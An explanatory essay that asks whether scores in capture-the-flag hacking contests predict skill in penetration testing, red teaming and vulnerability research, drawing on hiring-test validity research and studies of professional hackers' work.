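# Whether performance in hacking competitions predicts professional offensive security skill

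## Hacking competitions, offensive jobs and what prediction means

Capture the flag (CTF) is a hacking contest in which the organisers build programs or computer systems with deliberate security holes and hide a short string of text, the flag, behind each one. A team that breaks in finds the flag and submits it for points. Shellphish's *iCTF*, a history of one of the oldest university contests, dates the contest's first multi-site edition to December 2003, when fourteen American teams took part. *To Play or Not to Play* (Schneider, Neef and Koch, 2026), which looks back on twenty years of a Berlin student team, puts the number of teams today at almost a thousand and the number of contests at several hundred a year.

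Players treat CTFs as a sport and a way to learn, but employers also recruit from them. *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* (Cuevas, Hogan and colleagues, 2021) notes that the US National Security Agency, Google and Facebook all organise CTFs to find talent. Recruiting this way makes sense if people who do well in CTFs also do well at breaking into real systems for a living.

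AI evaluators make a similar assumption because they use the same tasks. *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* (2025), a review of how researchers test language models at hacking, found that CTF challenges were common in the testbeds it examined. If a high score only weakly predicts what a person can do in a real network, evaluators need a separate reason to think it strongly predicts what a model can do.

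### How the contests work

Most CTFs today follow the Jeopardy format, named after the American quiz show. Every team gets the same set of separate puzzles, sorted into categories such as web security, cryptography, forensics and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). Harder puzzles are worth more points. The contest commonly lasts 24 to 48 hours.

A very easy example comes from picoCTF, a contest that Carnegie Mellon University runs mainly for school students. CTFtime's *picoCTF Mod 26 Write Up* explains the puzzle, which is worth 10 points. The player sees a hint that mentions ROT13 and a line of gibberish that starts with "cvpbPGS", followed by text in curly brackets. ROT13 is a cipher that moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet, wrapping round from Z to A, so "cvpb" becomes "pico". The player can decode the whole line with a short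 script or a free website and submit the readable text as the flag, all within minutes. The player knows from the start that an answer exists, and the scoring system confirms it immediately.

The puzzle "zero_to_hero", worth 500 points in picoCTF 2019, is at the other end of the scale. Players received a compiled program and two of the system library files it ran with. The main library's maintainers had fixed a flaw called a double free, in which a program releases the same block of memory twice. To get around the fix, players had to overflow a buffer by one byte, falsify the recorded size of a memory block, and then corrupt the library's list of free blocks so that they could overwrite a pointer the program would later follow. Cuevas and colleagues judge that the hardest puzzles in the contest require knowledge similar to that needed for work on real systems. Of the 18,201 teams that solved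 at least one of the 124 puzzles, 13 solved them all, so someone who reports having "done picoCTF" may have been on a team that solved anywhere from one puzzle to all 124.

In an attack-defence contest, each team receives an identical virtual machine, typically running about eight flawed services. Teams have to find the flaws, fix their own services without breaking them, and exploit the same flaws on other teams' machines. The organisers plant new flags every round, so teams have to automate their attacks. A contest usually lasts around eight hours. Shellphish awards attack points for stolen flags and defence points for services that stay up and uncompromised. The best-known attack-defence contest is the final at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. Legitimate Business Syndicate's *What is Capture The Flag?* (2016), by a group that used to run the final, describes it as a test of time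 management and creativity as well as hacking. Attack-defence was the dominant format twenty years ago. Schneider and colleagues suggest that Jeopardy overtook it partly because Jeopardy contests are simpler and cheaper to host.

"King of the hill" is the name of two different games. In the version described in Order of the Overflow's *DEF CON CTF*, the organisers' page for the 2019 final, teams compete for the best solution to a shared problem, and each scoring round gives 10 points for first place, 6 for second and fewer down to fifth. In the version on the training site TryHackMe, described in Blackout's *King of the hill overview*, up to ten players try to break into one machine, and whoever gains full control writes their username into a protected file. That player earns 10 points for every full minute the name stays there, and the game ends after an hour. Bock, Hughey and Levin (2018),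 in *King of the Hill*, extended the idea to a whole network for a university class, so that students had to take one machine to reach the next.

A contest that mixes formats combines scores from different kinds of task into one total. At DEF CON in 2019, attack and defence each made up 40% of the total and king of the hill 20%. Teams with similar totals can have very different component scores. On the scoreboard in Order of the Overflow's *DEF CON CTF 2018*, HITCON finished with 726 points and A0E with 712, but HITCON had 184 points from king of the hill and A0E only 37. A0E made up most of that gap with a higher attack score and the maximum defence score.

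Standing practice labs have no closing date. Hack The Box's *Introduction to HTB Labs* says the largest part of the company's offering is "machines", which are whole virtual computers for the user to break into. The company also offers small single-technique challenges and "Pro Labs", which imitate a corporate network. A user's rank depends on the share of current material they have solved, with more than 20% earning the rank of "Hacker" and more than 90% that of "Guru". Taking full control of a machine counts as one unit, getting in as an ordinary user as half a unit, and solving a challenge as a tenth. The company retires a machine every week, but users keep the rank they have reached, so a rank shows the best a user has done, which may have been years ago.

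### Four offensive jobs

Employers hire people to attack computers for different purposes, and a person can be good at one of these jobs and mediocre at another.

A **penetration tester** breaks into a client's systems with permission, within an agreed time and scope, and reports the weaknesses. *CHECK penetration testing*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), likens this to a health check at the doctor's. The NCSC approves companies to test government systems and critical infrastructure under a scheme called CHECK. According to the NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Buyer's Guide* (2024), the scheme's standards cover the testers' technical competence and whether the company follows the prescribed method. The client should check afterwards that the team has removed whatever it left behind, and should get a report it can use to plan repairs. UK Government Security's skill descriptions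 for senior testers also include explaining complex issues at the right level for the audience. So a good tester covers the whole scope rather than stopping at the first way in, misses little that matters, does no damage and writes a report that people act on.

A **red teamer** imitates a real attacker with a goal, such as reaching a bank's payment system, usually without being noticed, and may need only one way in. *Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Radack, 2008) summarises advice on such covert tests from NIST, the US standards agency. Senior management consents to the test without the IT staff knowing. The client learns how its people respond to an attack but does not get a full list of vulnerabilities, and stealth makes the test slow and expensive. The Bank of England's *STAR-FS Penetration Test Report Specification* (2024), which covers tests of financial firms,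 calls for a summary suitable for the board, with a judgement on whether the firm's detection and response were above or below expectation. By that standard, a red team that gets caught may still have done its job well, provided the attack was realistic and the client learned from it.

A **vulnerability researcher** looks for unknown flaws in real software and shows that an attacker could exploit them. Nobody has planted a flaw to be found, and there may not be one. The most visible part of this work is the bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws and pays more for more serious ones. Cuevas and colleagues cite figures from the bounty platform HackerOne of 450,000 registered hackers and more than $62 million paid out. They also report that 30–40% of submissions to such programmes are duplicates. Only the first report earns the reward, so a researcher can spend weeks on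 a flaw and get nothing. Good performance means finding flaws that are new, real and serious and, in a bounty scheme, finding them first. The number of flaws found is a crude measure, because one flaw in a heavily defended browser may be worth more than dozens in neglected software.

A **state operator** carries out intrusions for a government, for espionage, sabotage or theft. Success means getting the intelligence or causing the intended effect, and often also keeping access for months, leaving no trace that leads back to the government and not damaging anything outside the target. Operators work inside a larger organisation, with analysts who choose targets and developers who write tools, so it is hard to credit an outcome to one person, and outsiders rarely see the outcome. NIST's 2017 list of cybersecurity work has a category called "collect and operate", the nearest public label for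 the job. When Cuevas and colleagues matched contest skills to that list, they picked specialties such as vulnerability assessment, exploitation analysis and digital forensics, but none from "collect and operate".

### Three claims about contest scores

People who say that CTFs identify good hackers may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

They may mean that contest players score well because they are already able. Chapman and Brumley (2013), in *picoCTF*, found some support for this in the first edition of that contest, which drew nearly 10,000 school students. Students with earlier experience of computer science, especially discrete mathematics and hacking, did better on average. A team's final score also rose with the time it spent (a correlation of 0.5), but this is harder to interpret because longer hours could reflect keenness,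 learning during the contest or more puzzles attempted.

People who say that hacking competitions predict professional skill may mean that competing improves it. This would be an example of *transfer*, the carrying over of skill learned on one kind of task to another. *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* states that empirical research has shown that people can apply techniques from CTFs in real penetration tests. If so, that would be a good reason to use contests for training, but it would not show that the person who came first will make a better tester than the person who came fortieth, since both may have learned the same amount. A contest could also predict skill without transfer, just as an eye test predicts who will be able to read road signs without improving anyone's sight.

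Prediction can also mean that an employer learns something new from a high score. If every high scorer also has a strong work history and interviews well, the score may predict performance well and still change no hiring decision. For a nineteen-year-old with no degree and no job history, the same score could be the best evidence available. It also matters whether the candidate earned the score alone or in a team. The top picoCTF teams in 2019 divided the puzzles among specialists, and some online teams have fifty or more members, so a second place listed on a CV may owe a great deal to teammates who solved other kinds of puzzles, such as cryptography.

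Competition scores predict professional skill if able people score well, whether or not competing teaches them anything. To be useful to a recruiter, a score must also add information to the rest of the application.

### What a correlation of 0.3 means for one candidate

Hiring researchers call the outcome a test is meant to predict the *criterion*. Here it is performance in offensive work. The four jobs show why a study must specify how it measures that performance, because supervisors' ratings, the number of serious flaws found and the success of an intrusion could each give a different answer. The *validity coefficient* is the correlation between test scores and the criterion. It runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means the score doesn't help in a straight-line prediction and 1 means it predicts the criterion exactly.

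This example uses a coefficient of 0.3 purely for illustration. It assumes that contest scores and job performance both follow a bell curve, and that the coefficient comes from people like the applicants, since it can be higher or lower if researchers studied only a selected group. An employer that hires 100 people at random will get about 50 who perform above average. If it hires 100 from the upper half of the contest scores, it will get about 60. The gain is useful to an organisation that hires in bulk, and it costs little if the scores are already public.

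The same coefficient is much less useful for judging a single applicant. Choosing the higher scorer of two candidates picks the better performer about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Squaring the coefficient gives 0.09, so differences in score account for 9% of the variation in performance, and the rest is related to factors the contest did not capture.

Even an outstanding competition score raises the estimate of job performance only modestly. A candidate who scores two standard deviations above the mean is ahead of roughly 98% of the other contestants. The best single guess is that this person will perform 0.6 standard deviations above average on the job, better than about 73% of colleagues. However, 95% of candidates with this score would fall between the 10th and 99th percentiles of job performance, and about one in four would perform below average.

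## What research on hiring tests leads one to expect

Psychologists have spent about a century comparing people's scores on hiring tests with how well they do the job. Hacking contests are close to one of the standard tests, the *work-sample test*, in which a candidate performs part of the job. Roth, Bobko and McFarland (2005), in *A meta-analysis of work sample test validity*, require the tasks to be physically or psychologically similar to those on the job. They also say that the procedure should be the same for everyone and that experts in the occupation should help design the scoring.

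It seems reasonable to treat a CTF as a partial work sample. Players exploit a flaw instead of describing how they would do it, and every team in a Jeopardy contest faces the same puzzles and automatic scoring. But players don't have to agree a scope with a client or write a report, so the contest covers only part of any offensive job. Some easy puzzles are also closer to a knowledge test. The ROT13 puzzle in picoCTF, for instance, mostly tests whether the player recognises a well-known cipher. A CTF therefore probably predicts job performance somewhat less well than a test that an employer has built around the job.

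### How well work samples predict performance

For a long time, psychologists thought work samples were among the best hiring tests. Hunter and Hunter (1984), in *Validity and Utility of Alternative Predictors of Job Performance*, pooled earlier studies and found a validity coefficient of 0.54 for work samples. That figure was for selection based on current job performance, which in practice means choosing among people who can already do the work. Schmidt and Hunter (1998), in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, gave the same figure, the highest among the 19 methods they reviewed.

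The current estimate is 0.33. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, went back over the research behind the 1998 list and lowered most of the figures. These are the ones that matter most to somebody hiring a hacker:

| Hiring method | Schmidt and Hunter | Sackett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview (same planned questions for everyone) | 0.51 | 0.42 |
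| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work-sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 |

On average, structured interviews predict performance better than work samples do, although their validity varies more from one setting to another. Sackett and colleagues' estimates imply that validity is above 0.21 for work samples in about 90% of settings, and above 0.18 for structured interviews. Years of experience predict very little, so an employer that turns down a good contest player for someone who has simply been in the industry longer may be choosing a very weak predictor over a modest one.

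The figure for work samples fell mainly because the old evidence was poor. Schmidt and Hunter relied on a 1974 review in which Roth and colleagues found several problems. It counted some written knowledge tests as work samples. Some of its studies compared only the best third of workers with the worst third, which makes a relationship look stronger than it is. In other studies, the people who rated job performance had run the test or knew the results, so a good test score could have influenced the rating. Six correlations with this flaw averaged 0.69. A study of hackers could easily have the same flaw, since managers often know which of their staff have won famous contests.

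Roth and colleagues left out flawed results and pooled 54 studies covering 10,469 people. The average correlation between test scores and job performance was 0.26. They then corrected for the unreliability of supervisors' ratings, since the correlation between two supervisors' ratings of the same worker is only about 0.60. Dividing 0.26 by the square root of 0.60 gives about 0.34, an estimate of the correlation if performance were measured perfectly. Some of the studies used more reliable measures than ratings and needed less correction, which lowers the estimate to 0.33.

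This evidence has a large gap because only one of the 54 studies followed applicants. The other 53 tested people who already had the job. Work samples also overlap with tests of cognitive ability. Scores on the two correlated at 0.32, and Roth and colleagues estimated that adding a work sample to an ability test raised validity by only 0.06. If CTFs are similar, a high score will add little information about a candidate who already has excellent exam results.

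### Knowledge tests for military recruits

Armed forces select cyber staff from large numbers of applicants, many with no relevant work history. HumRRO, a non-profit American research organisation, developed a knowledge test for selecting entry-level cyber staff for the US military. By 2019, tens of thousands of applicants were taking it each year. HumRRO's description doesn't give a validity coefficient, and wide use alone doesn't show that a test predicts performance. Because the test is for entry-level cyber jobs in general, even a good coefficient might not apply to people who attack systems.

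Sackett and colleagues report that knowledge test scores had an average correlation of 0.31 with job performance, before any adjustment, in 59 studies that used a test written for the job. The average across all 164 studies was only 0.22, because some of them used tests with no obvious connection to the job, such as mechanical aptitude tests for stenographers. This suggests that a candidate's CTF score in a relevant category may be more useful to an employer than their overall total. A company that tests websites, for example, should probably give more weight to a candidate's results on web puzzles than on cryptography.

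### When an employer hires only high scorers

A correlation among employees can be much weaker than the correlation among the people who applied. Suppose a company hires only people who finish near the top of major CTFs. Its staff all have similar contest scores, so the small differences between them can't explain much of the variation in their work, even if contest skill matters a great deal. Psychologists call this *range restriction*, and they have a standard formula to correct for it:

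r_c = r·u / √(1 + r²(u² − 1))

Here r is the correlation among staff, u is the spread (standard deviation) of applicants' scores divided by the spread of staff scores, and r_c is the estimated correlation among all applicants. Suppose the correlation among staff is 0.20 and applicants' scores are twice as spread out as staff scores. The top of the fraction is 0.20 × 2 = 0.40, and the bottom is the square root of 1 + 0.04 × 3, which is about 1.06. The estimated correlation among applicants is therefore about 0.38, nearly double the correlation among staff. To halve the spread in this way, an employer would have to hire roughly the top quarter of applicants based only on contest score.

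Hiring researchers disagree about how often to use this correction. Sackett and colleagues argue that earlier reviews used it far too freely. Most studies test existing staff whom the employer chose some other way, perhaps by interview, which narrows the range of test scores only slightly. If interview and test scores correlate at 0.5 and the employer hires the 30% of applicants who interview best, the spread of test scores among those hired is about 90% of the spread among all applicants. If the employer hires the top 30% on the test itself, it is 52%.

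The choice of statistical corrections can greatly change how well a hiring test appears to predict job performance. One review of ability tests in Europe found an average correlation of 0.29, then raised it to 0.62 by correcting for unreliable ratings and range restriction. The review based its range restriction correction on a minority of the studies but applied it to all of them, although 78% had tested existing staff. Sackett and colleagues correct only for unreliable ratings, which gives 0.40.

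Critics reply that leaving out the correction is also a subjective choice, and that it lowers the estimates. They also object that Sackett and colleagues did not account for job complexity, and think it is too early to give ability tests a smaller role in hiring. However, newer studies find a lower correlation even before any correction. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (Sackett, Demeke and colleagues, 2023) found an average uncorrected correlation of 0.16 between ability and job performance across 153 samples from this century.

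The dispute makes little difference to the estimate for work samples. Roth and colleagues didn't correct for range restriction either, and Sackett and colleagues calculate that correcting for the most restriction they find plausible would raise the figure only from 0.33 to 0.36. Correction could matter much more for CTFs. If a company shortlists people by contest ranking, it narrows the range of scores directly, so a correlation among its staff may need a large correction. The correction will probably be very small if the company hires through interviews and ignores contests.

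### How hiring can hide a real relationship

Range restriction weakens a correlation. When an employer selects on several qualities at once, hiring can also remove the correlation or even reverse it among the people hired.

Suppose that half of all applicants have contest skill (x = 1) and half don't (x = 0). Half are also thorough (z = 1) and half aren't (z = 0), and the two qualities are unrelated. Job performance is x + 2z, so thoroughness matters twice as much as contest skill. The employer hires anyone who has at least one of the two qualities. There are four equally common kinds of applicant:

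| Contest skill (x) | Thoroughness (z) | Job performance (x + 2z) | Hired? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | Yes |

Among applicants, those with contest skill would perform at 2 on average and those without it at 1, and the correlation between contest skill and performance would be about 0.45. Among those hired, people with contest skill still average 2, because half of them perform at 1 and half at 3. But everyone hired without contest skill also performs at 2, so the correlation is zero.

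Contest skill still adds one point to the job performance of everyone who has it. It looks useless among staff because the employer rejected every applicant who had neither quality, so any employee without contest skill must be thorough. If thoroughness mattered three times as much as contest skill, the correlation between contest skill and job performance would be about 0.32 among applicants and −0.19 among staff. A manager who looked only at staff might conclude that contest players make worse employees, but would be wrong to hire fewer of them for that reason.

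The formula for range restriction doesn't help here, because it multiplies the correlation among staff by u, which leaves a correlation of zero at zero. It also assumes that the employer selected on contest scores alone, but this employer selected on thoroughness too.

Statisticians call this kind of selection effect Berkson's paradox. The blog post *Berkson's paradox* (2015) gives a similar example, in which a university scores applicants on contests and on job performance, each from 0 to 100, and admits anyone whose scores total at least 150. If the two scores are unrelated and evenly spread among applicants, the correlation between them among those admitted is −0.5.

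### Programming contests at Google

Peter Norvig, a director of research at Google, said in a talk called *How Computers Learn* that Google had applied machine learning to its hiring and found that winning programming contests was "a negative factor for performing well on the job". *Being good at programming competitions correlates negatively with being good* (good coders code, great reuse, 2015) drew attention to the remark. Norvig suggested that contest winners are used to producing a solution quickly and moving on, while the job suits people who take their time and check their work. People could easily make the same argument about CTF players, although Google's finding was about programming contests rather than hacking contests.

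Bartholomew Furrow, a former engineering lead for Code Jam, Google's programming contest, gives some of the background in *No, programming competitions don't produce bad engineers* (2017). By his account, a team at Google built a model in the mid-2000s to find which employee characteristics went with good performance, and participation in programming contests got a negative score. The model treated the winner of a major contest the same as someone who had lost an uncompetitive regional round. Many of the characteristics were also correlated with one another, which made each one's score hard to interpret. Furrow says that senior engineers criticised the study heavily and that the project ended soon afterwards, though he warns that this part is hearsay and probably exaggerated.

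Furrow also thinks that Google gave contests too much weight when hiring in the early 2000s. It took him on as an intern after one phone interview, when he had a physics degree, no experience and a good finish in Code Jam.

If employers give contest results too much weight in hiring, that could explain a negative correlation between contest skill and job performance among their staff. Bernhardsson (2015), in *Norvig's claim that programming competitions correlate negatively with being good*, simulated applicants whose contest skill had a slight positive correlation with what matters in the job. When the simulated employer hired perfectly, the correlation among its staff was almost 0.2. When it put too much weight on contests, the correlation turned negative, and lowering the weight a little made it positive again. Because every measure of ability is noisy, Bernhardsson recommends giving some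 weight, but not too much, to any measure that correlates positively with performance, including contests.

Norvig had already described a similar oddity in a 2009 interview, which *Interviewing* (2010) quotes. Among the people Google hired, one of the best predictors of success was getting the worst possible score from one interviewer. A bottom score would presumably count heavily against most candidates, so the few hired despite one probably had something else very strongly in their favour.

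The contest finding may have been due to chance. A later comment on Hacker News, a technology forum, says that the correlation held in a small initial data set and disappeared when Google gathered more data. The commenter, whom another user identifies as Norvig, apologises for the confusion. He adds that people who collect data on many rare events will find some that correlate with performance by chance, and can then make up a story to explain them. Few people win programming contests, so a handful of disappointing hires could have produced the original result.

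If the comment is genuine, Google's experience gives employers no reason to count a contest win against a candidate. It also doesn't show that contest performance is unrelated to job performance, a conclusion one Hacker News user asked about, because Google's data covered only people it had hired. A correlation near zero among them is compatible with a positive one among applicants.

### What to expect from a CTF score

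A reasonable guess is that hacking contest results correlate at 0.2 to 0.3 with job performance among applicants. I put this slightly below the 0.33 for work samples because a contest covers less of the job and a team's result may depend heavily on one or two members. The guess is based on research into other occupations, so it could easily be wrong for a particular offensive job. It may be too low for vulnerability research, which is mostly finding and exploiting flaws, and too high for penetration testing, where the client also needs thorough coverage and a clear report.

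With a correlation this modest, the best contest player is unlikely to be the best employee. *Why the tails come apart* gives an example from baseball, where the pitches that leave the hand fastest aren't the fastest to cross the plate, though the two speeds are closely related. If contest scores and job performance both follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.25, the top scorer out of 1,000 applicants would be a good hire, but around 200 of the others would probably do the job better.

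Within an elite team, the correlation between contest scores and job performance may be too weak to notice. If the correlation is 0.25 among applicants and an employer hires the top 10% by contest score, it falls to about 0.1 among those hired. It could drop to zero or below if the employer also hired some people with weak contest results for their other strengths. A small team makes the relationship even harder to detect, because in a group of twenty, chance alone can produce a correlation as high as 0.4 or as low as −0.4 when the true correlation is zero. A team leader who finds that former champions perform no better than their colleagues has therefore learned very little about whether to favour contest players among future applicants.

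## How competition tasks compare with professional work

How well a contest works as a hiring test depends partly on how much of the job its tasks cover. Happe and Cito (2023), in *Understanding Hackers' Work*, describe the job in detail. They interviewed twelve people, most of them in Central Europe, who attack clients' systems for a living and had at least four years' experience in IT security. They looked for interviewees at security companies and conferences and among finalists of public security challenges, so the group may be friendlier to contests than the profession as a whole. The interviewees described five main kinds of assignment:

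| Assignment | Days of effort | Team size | Covert? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability assessment (a broad check for known weaknesses) | 2–4 | 1 | Not usually |
| Penetration test of a single target, such as a web application | 5–10 | 1–2 | Optional |
| Internal network test (the tester starts inside the network) | 7–10 | 1–2 | Optional |
| Test of industrial control systems | 7–10 | 1–2 | Never |
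| Red team engagement | 30 or more | 3–4 | Always |

A penetration tester may do any of the first four.

### An engagement from start to finish

Competitions focus on the middle stage of a professional engagement, when the tester breaks into the target. The ratings below are judgements based on each format's usual rules, and individual contests vary.

| Stage | Jeopardy | Attack-defence | Practice labs |
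|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing the scope | No | No | No |
| Reconnaissance | A little | A little | Yes |
| Initial access | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Moving through a network | Rarely | Rarely | In network labs only |
| Avoiding detection | No | A little | Rarely |
| Judging business impact | No | No | No |
| Reporting | No | No | No |

Before a test starts, the client and the tester agree on what the tester may attack and how much the client will reveal. Happe and Cito's interviewees overwhelmingly wanted clients to reveal more, such as login details or source code, because this saves time and allows a more complete test. In a power plant, a careless test could be catastrophic, so the two sides may hold a workshop to choose which attacks are worth the risk, and the tester tries only those. Contest organisers make these decisions for the players, so a contest can't show whether someone would notice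 that a client had left its most important system out of the test.

Reconnaissance means finding out what there is to attack. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Using Capture the Flag Games in University Courses* (Vykopal, Švábenský and Chang, 2020) explains that a Jeopardy puzzle often consists of a file or a network address with very little instruction. This gives players some practice at reconnaissance, but they know that the answer lies in that file or at that address. In attack-defence, each team has its own copy of the machine it is attacking, which real attackers rarely have. Practice labs are closer to professional work because users have to discover what a machine is running. A red team has far more to search. It may study a whole company, including which employees might fall for a fraudulent message, and then learn how the company normally works so that its attack blends in.

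All three formats give players plenty of practice at breaking in, but often with different techniques from those needed on a client's system. Web testers told Happe and Cito that they seldom find the injection flaws that were common ten years ago, in which a program runs a user's text as a command. Modern web frameworks block many of these attacks by default, and the flaws now serve mainly as teaching examples. Testers spend most of their time on authorisation. They log in as one user and try to reach another user's data, so they have to work out who should be able to see what. A puzzle can contain an authorisation flaw too, but a player doesn't have to make that judgement, because reaching the flag confirms that the data was off limits.

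Real attackers also get in by deceiving people, which is called social engineering. Contest puzzles mostly cover technical subjects such as cryptography and network security, and neglect social engineering. Savin, Asseri and colleagues, from the US Naval Academy, the Navy and the NSA, warn in *Battle Ground* (2023) that someone who excels at exploiting compiled programs may have no talent for deceiving people. This is their professional opinion, which they didn't test.

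Once inside a network, an attacker usually has to move from one machine to others. In most internal network tests the main target is Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing an organisation's users and computers. The tester may find a password in network traffic or a shared folder, use it to log in elsewhere, and repeat this until they control an administrator's account for the whole network. Testers mostly exploit poor configuration and known flaws. One interviewee said that "you don't hunt for 0-days during an Active Directory assignment" (0-days are flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about). Jeopardy puzzles are separate, so solving one rarely gives access to the next. In attack-defence contests, every opponent runs the same services, so a team can reuse an attack without exploring further. Labs that imitate a corporate network give practice in moving between machines,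 but single-machine labs don't.

Internal network testers usually start quietly, avoiding some automated attacks that defenders would notice or that might crash a service, and get louder later. Red teams have to stay quiet throughout. Jeopardy puzzles and most lab machines have no defender to hide from. Attack-defence players face opponents who may patch a flaw if they notice an attack, but they earn points for stealing flags and keeping services up, not for staying hidden. This difference matters less for ordinary penetration tests. Clients commonly turn off firewalls for a web test to save time, and some testers want antivirus software disabled because they think evading it takes time but no skill.

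A tester also has to tell the client which findings matter most. Jeopardy points usually reflect how difficult a puzzle is, but a client cares about the consequences of a flaw. A default password on the payroll system may matter more than an ingenious attack on a server that holds nothing of value. Players don't have to make that judgement in any of the three formats.

Competitions also do not score reports. Some evidence suggests that people who capture flags can explain what they did. Vykopal and colleagues cite a study by Chothia and Novakovic in which students' success at capturing flags correlated highly with their marks for written answers about the same challenges. Contest players also publish walkthroughs of their solutions, but they write these for other hackers. Professionals writing a report for a client have to persuade managers to pay for repairs and tell engineers what to fix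 first.

### What a flag makes easier

A contest player knows that a flaw exists, but a penetration tester who has found nothing after three days has to decide whether the system is sound or they missed something. Happe and Cito's interviewees worried about overlooking a flaw that a criminal would later exploit. To guard against this, they used checklists and consulted colleagues, though at least one admitted that motivation drops after three or four days on the same web application. A tester who takes over a network early will note how and then spend the remaining time looking for other ways in. A contest player who did the same would be wasting time, so contests largely do not test thoroughness.

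Vulnerability researchers also have to decide which software to examine. *The Industrial Age of Hacking* proposes making this choice a deliberate step in the search for flaws. A researcher who chooses badly can spend months on a program that has no serious flaw or that nobody uses. Contest organisers choose the program for the players, so scores don't measure how well players pick targets.

Players also learn immediately from the scoring system whether an answer is right. Savin and colleagues observed an hour-long attack-defence game between two student teams, in which players regularly checked the scoreboard. A professional often has to interpret an ambiguous result alone. If a web application returns an error, the tester may have found a flaw, triggered a filter that is working properly or hit a harmless bug. If it returns data, the tester may not be able to tell whose data it is. Testers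 can ask the client, but they try not to because it takes time. Contest players also have to persist without knowing whether they are on the right track, but they don't have to decide without confirmation that they have found something real.

Mistakes in a contest usually have no consequences. Many contests allow unlimited wrong answers without a penalty, as did the two that Vykopal and colleagues ran as homework for a security course in Singapore. Among the 37 students in their study, those who submitted more wrong answers tended to do worse in the midterm test (a correlation of −0.47). This suggests that wrong answers indicate something about ability that the score doesn't measure, although the study was small and the researchers looked at many correlations.

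On a client's network, a wrong attempt can alert the defenders or stop a service that people depend on. Professionals therefore need to predict side effects and sometimes decide not to try an attack. Attack-defence contests test part of this skill because a team loses points if its repairs break its own services, but teams have no reason to care about damaging anyone else's services.

The last difference is that professional work goes on for longer. A Jeopardy contest takes a weekend, while a red team engagement takes at least 30 days, so team members have to keep records and pass information to one another. Happe and Cito note that it is difficult to speed up an operation by adding people partway through, because newcomers don't know the target as well as the others do. A contest can show how well someone concentrates for 48 hours without testing whether their notes would make sense to a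 colleague three weeks later.

### The case that hard contests resemble real work

These gaps might matter little if contests test the hardest part of offensive work. People who hold this view can point to the harder puzzles in reverse engineering and in "pwn", the players' term for exploiting compiled programs.

For *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes* (2019), Votipka, Rabin and colleagues asked 16 reverse engineers to recreate a recent piece of work on screen. They found a common process with three phases. The engineer gets an overview of the program, scans the most promising parts to form guesses about them, and tests those guesses by running the program or reading a small section closely. The results lead to new guesses, so the engineer repeats the last two phases until they have what they need. For example, someone who sees a call to strcpy, a function that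 copies text without checking its length, may guess that an attacker could overflow a block of memory. They then check whether text from outside the program can reach that call.

A player who gets a compiled program without its source code has to do much the same work that a vulnerability researcher often does when writing an exploit for real software. The picoCTF puzzle "zero_to_hero" is one example.

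Contests may also be an efficient way to build the experience experts rely on. Votipka and colleagues found that experience helps reverse engineers decide where to search and recognise possible flaws. A regular player probably encounters more planted flaws in a year than most researchers find in real software. Happe and Cito's interviewees said skills carried over between contests and work in both directions. They valued puzzles for their narrow focus, which makes them a quick way to learn about one type of flaw. One interviewee reported often coming across systems at work that were familiar from CTFs and already knowing how to attack them.

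Some contest tasks may be even closer to the job. *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025) states that leading contests may require players to exploit zero-days, which is real vulnerability research. *Cybench* (2024), which uses 40 contest tasks to test language models, says contest tasks range from toy puzzles to highly accurate simulations of professional hacking. Both are general descriptions by researchers who use contest tasks themselves, so they are weaker evidence than a comparison of particular puzzles with particular jobs would be.

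The hardest puzzles can also demand more technical skill than ordinary client work. Happe and Cito concluded from their interviews that reverse engineering isn't typical of offensive work. Testers who work for clients mostly look for configuration errors, known flaws and new instances of known types of flaw. Reverse engineering is common in tests of industrial systems, which often use undocumented protocols, but testers frequently have to abandon it when time runs out. A player who can solve "zero_to_hero" may therefore have skills that many penetration testers never use.

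An employer could reasonably hire that player, expecting report writing and Active Directory to be easier to learn than advanced exploitation. Whether this works depends on how quickly strong players learn the missing skills and whether they want to, and none of these studies followed contest players into a job to find out.

Competition tasks can also be difficult without being realistic. Vykopal and colleagues point out that some puzzles are hard because the organisers made them ambiguous, added artificial obstacles or required a lot of guessing. Practitioners who specialise in industrial systems told Happe and Cito that they found CTFs introductory and shallow.

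Real programs are also much bigger than contest programs. A web browser has millions of lines of code, while a contest program has to be small enough for a team to understand in a weekend. Votipka and colleagues cite an experiment in which people needed 39 minutes on average to answer common questions about extracts of fewer than 150 lines. Participants in their own study had spent between several hours and several weeks on the programs they demonstrated. The researchers considered giving everyone a toy program instead, but decided this would limit the depth of the process they could observe. Hard puzzles are therefore good practice for examining a suspicious piece of code and building an exploit, but much less good practice for finding that code.

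Some vulnerability research takes years. Happe and Cito give the example of James Kettle, who spent that long investigating HTTP request smuggling, an attack that exploits differences in how web servers determine where one request ends and the next begins. A weekend competition can't test whether someone would persist for years with an idea that might lead nowhere.

### A contest with a client and a report

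The Collegiate Penetration Testing Competition (CPTC) includes much of the professional work that other contests leave out. Teams of students spend three days at the Rochester Institute of Technology testing the systems of a fictional company. Organisers play the company's staff and walk into the teams' rooms with questions and concerns. At the end, each team presents its findings to judges, who score and rank the teams on that basis.

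Ducoste, Bleiman and colleagues, in *An Examination of Industry Standards of Success within Penetration Testing Groups*, interviewed 18 teams from the 2018 and 2019 national events. Sixteen discussed reporting as part of their performance. One team took a screenshot of each finding as it was made and filed the screenshots in order. A member of another team said they had put everything into one folder and then struggled to find the evidence for the report. A third team lost track of whether anyone had got into a particular machine. Some teams found interruptions by visitors stressful because they had to work out who each visitor was and how to talk to them.

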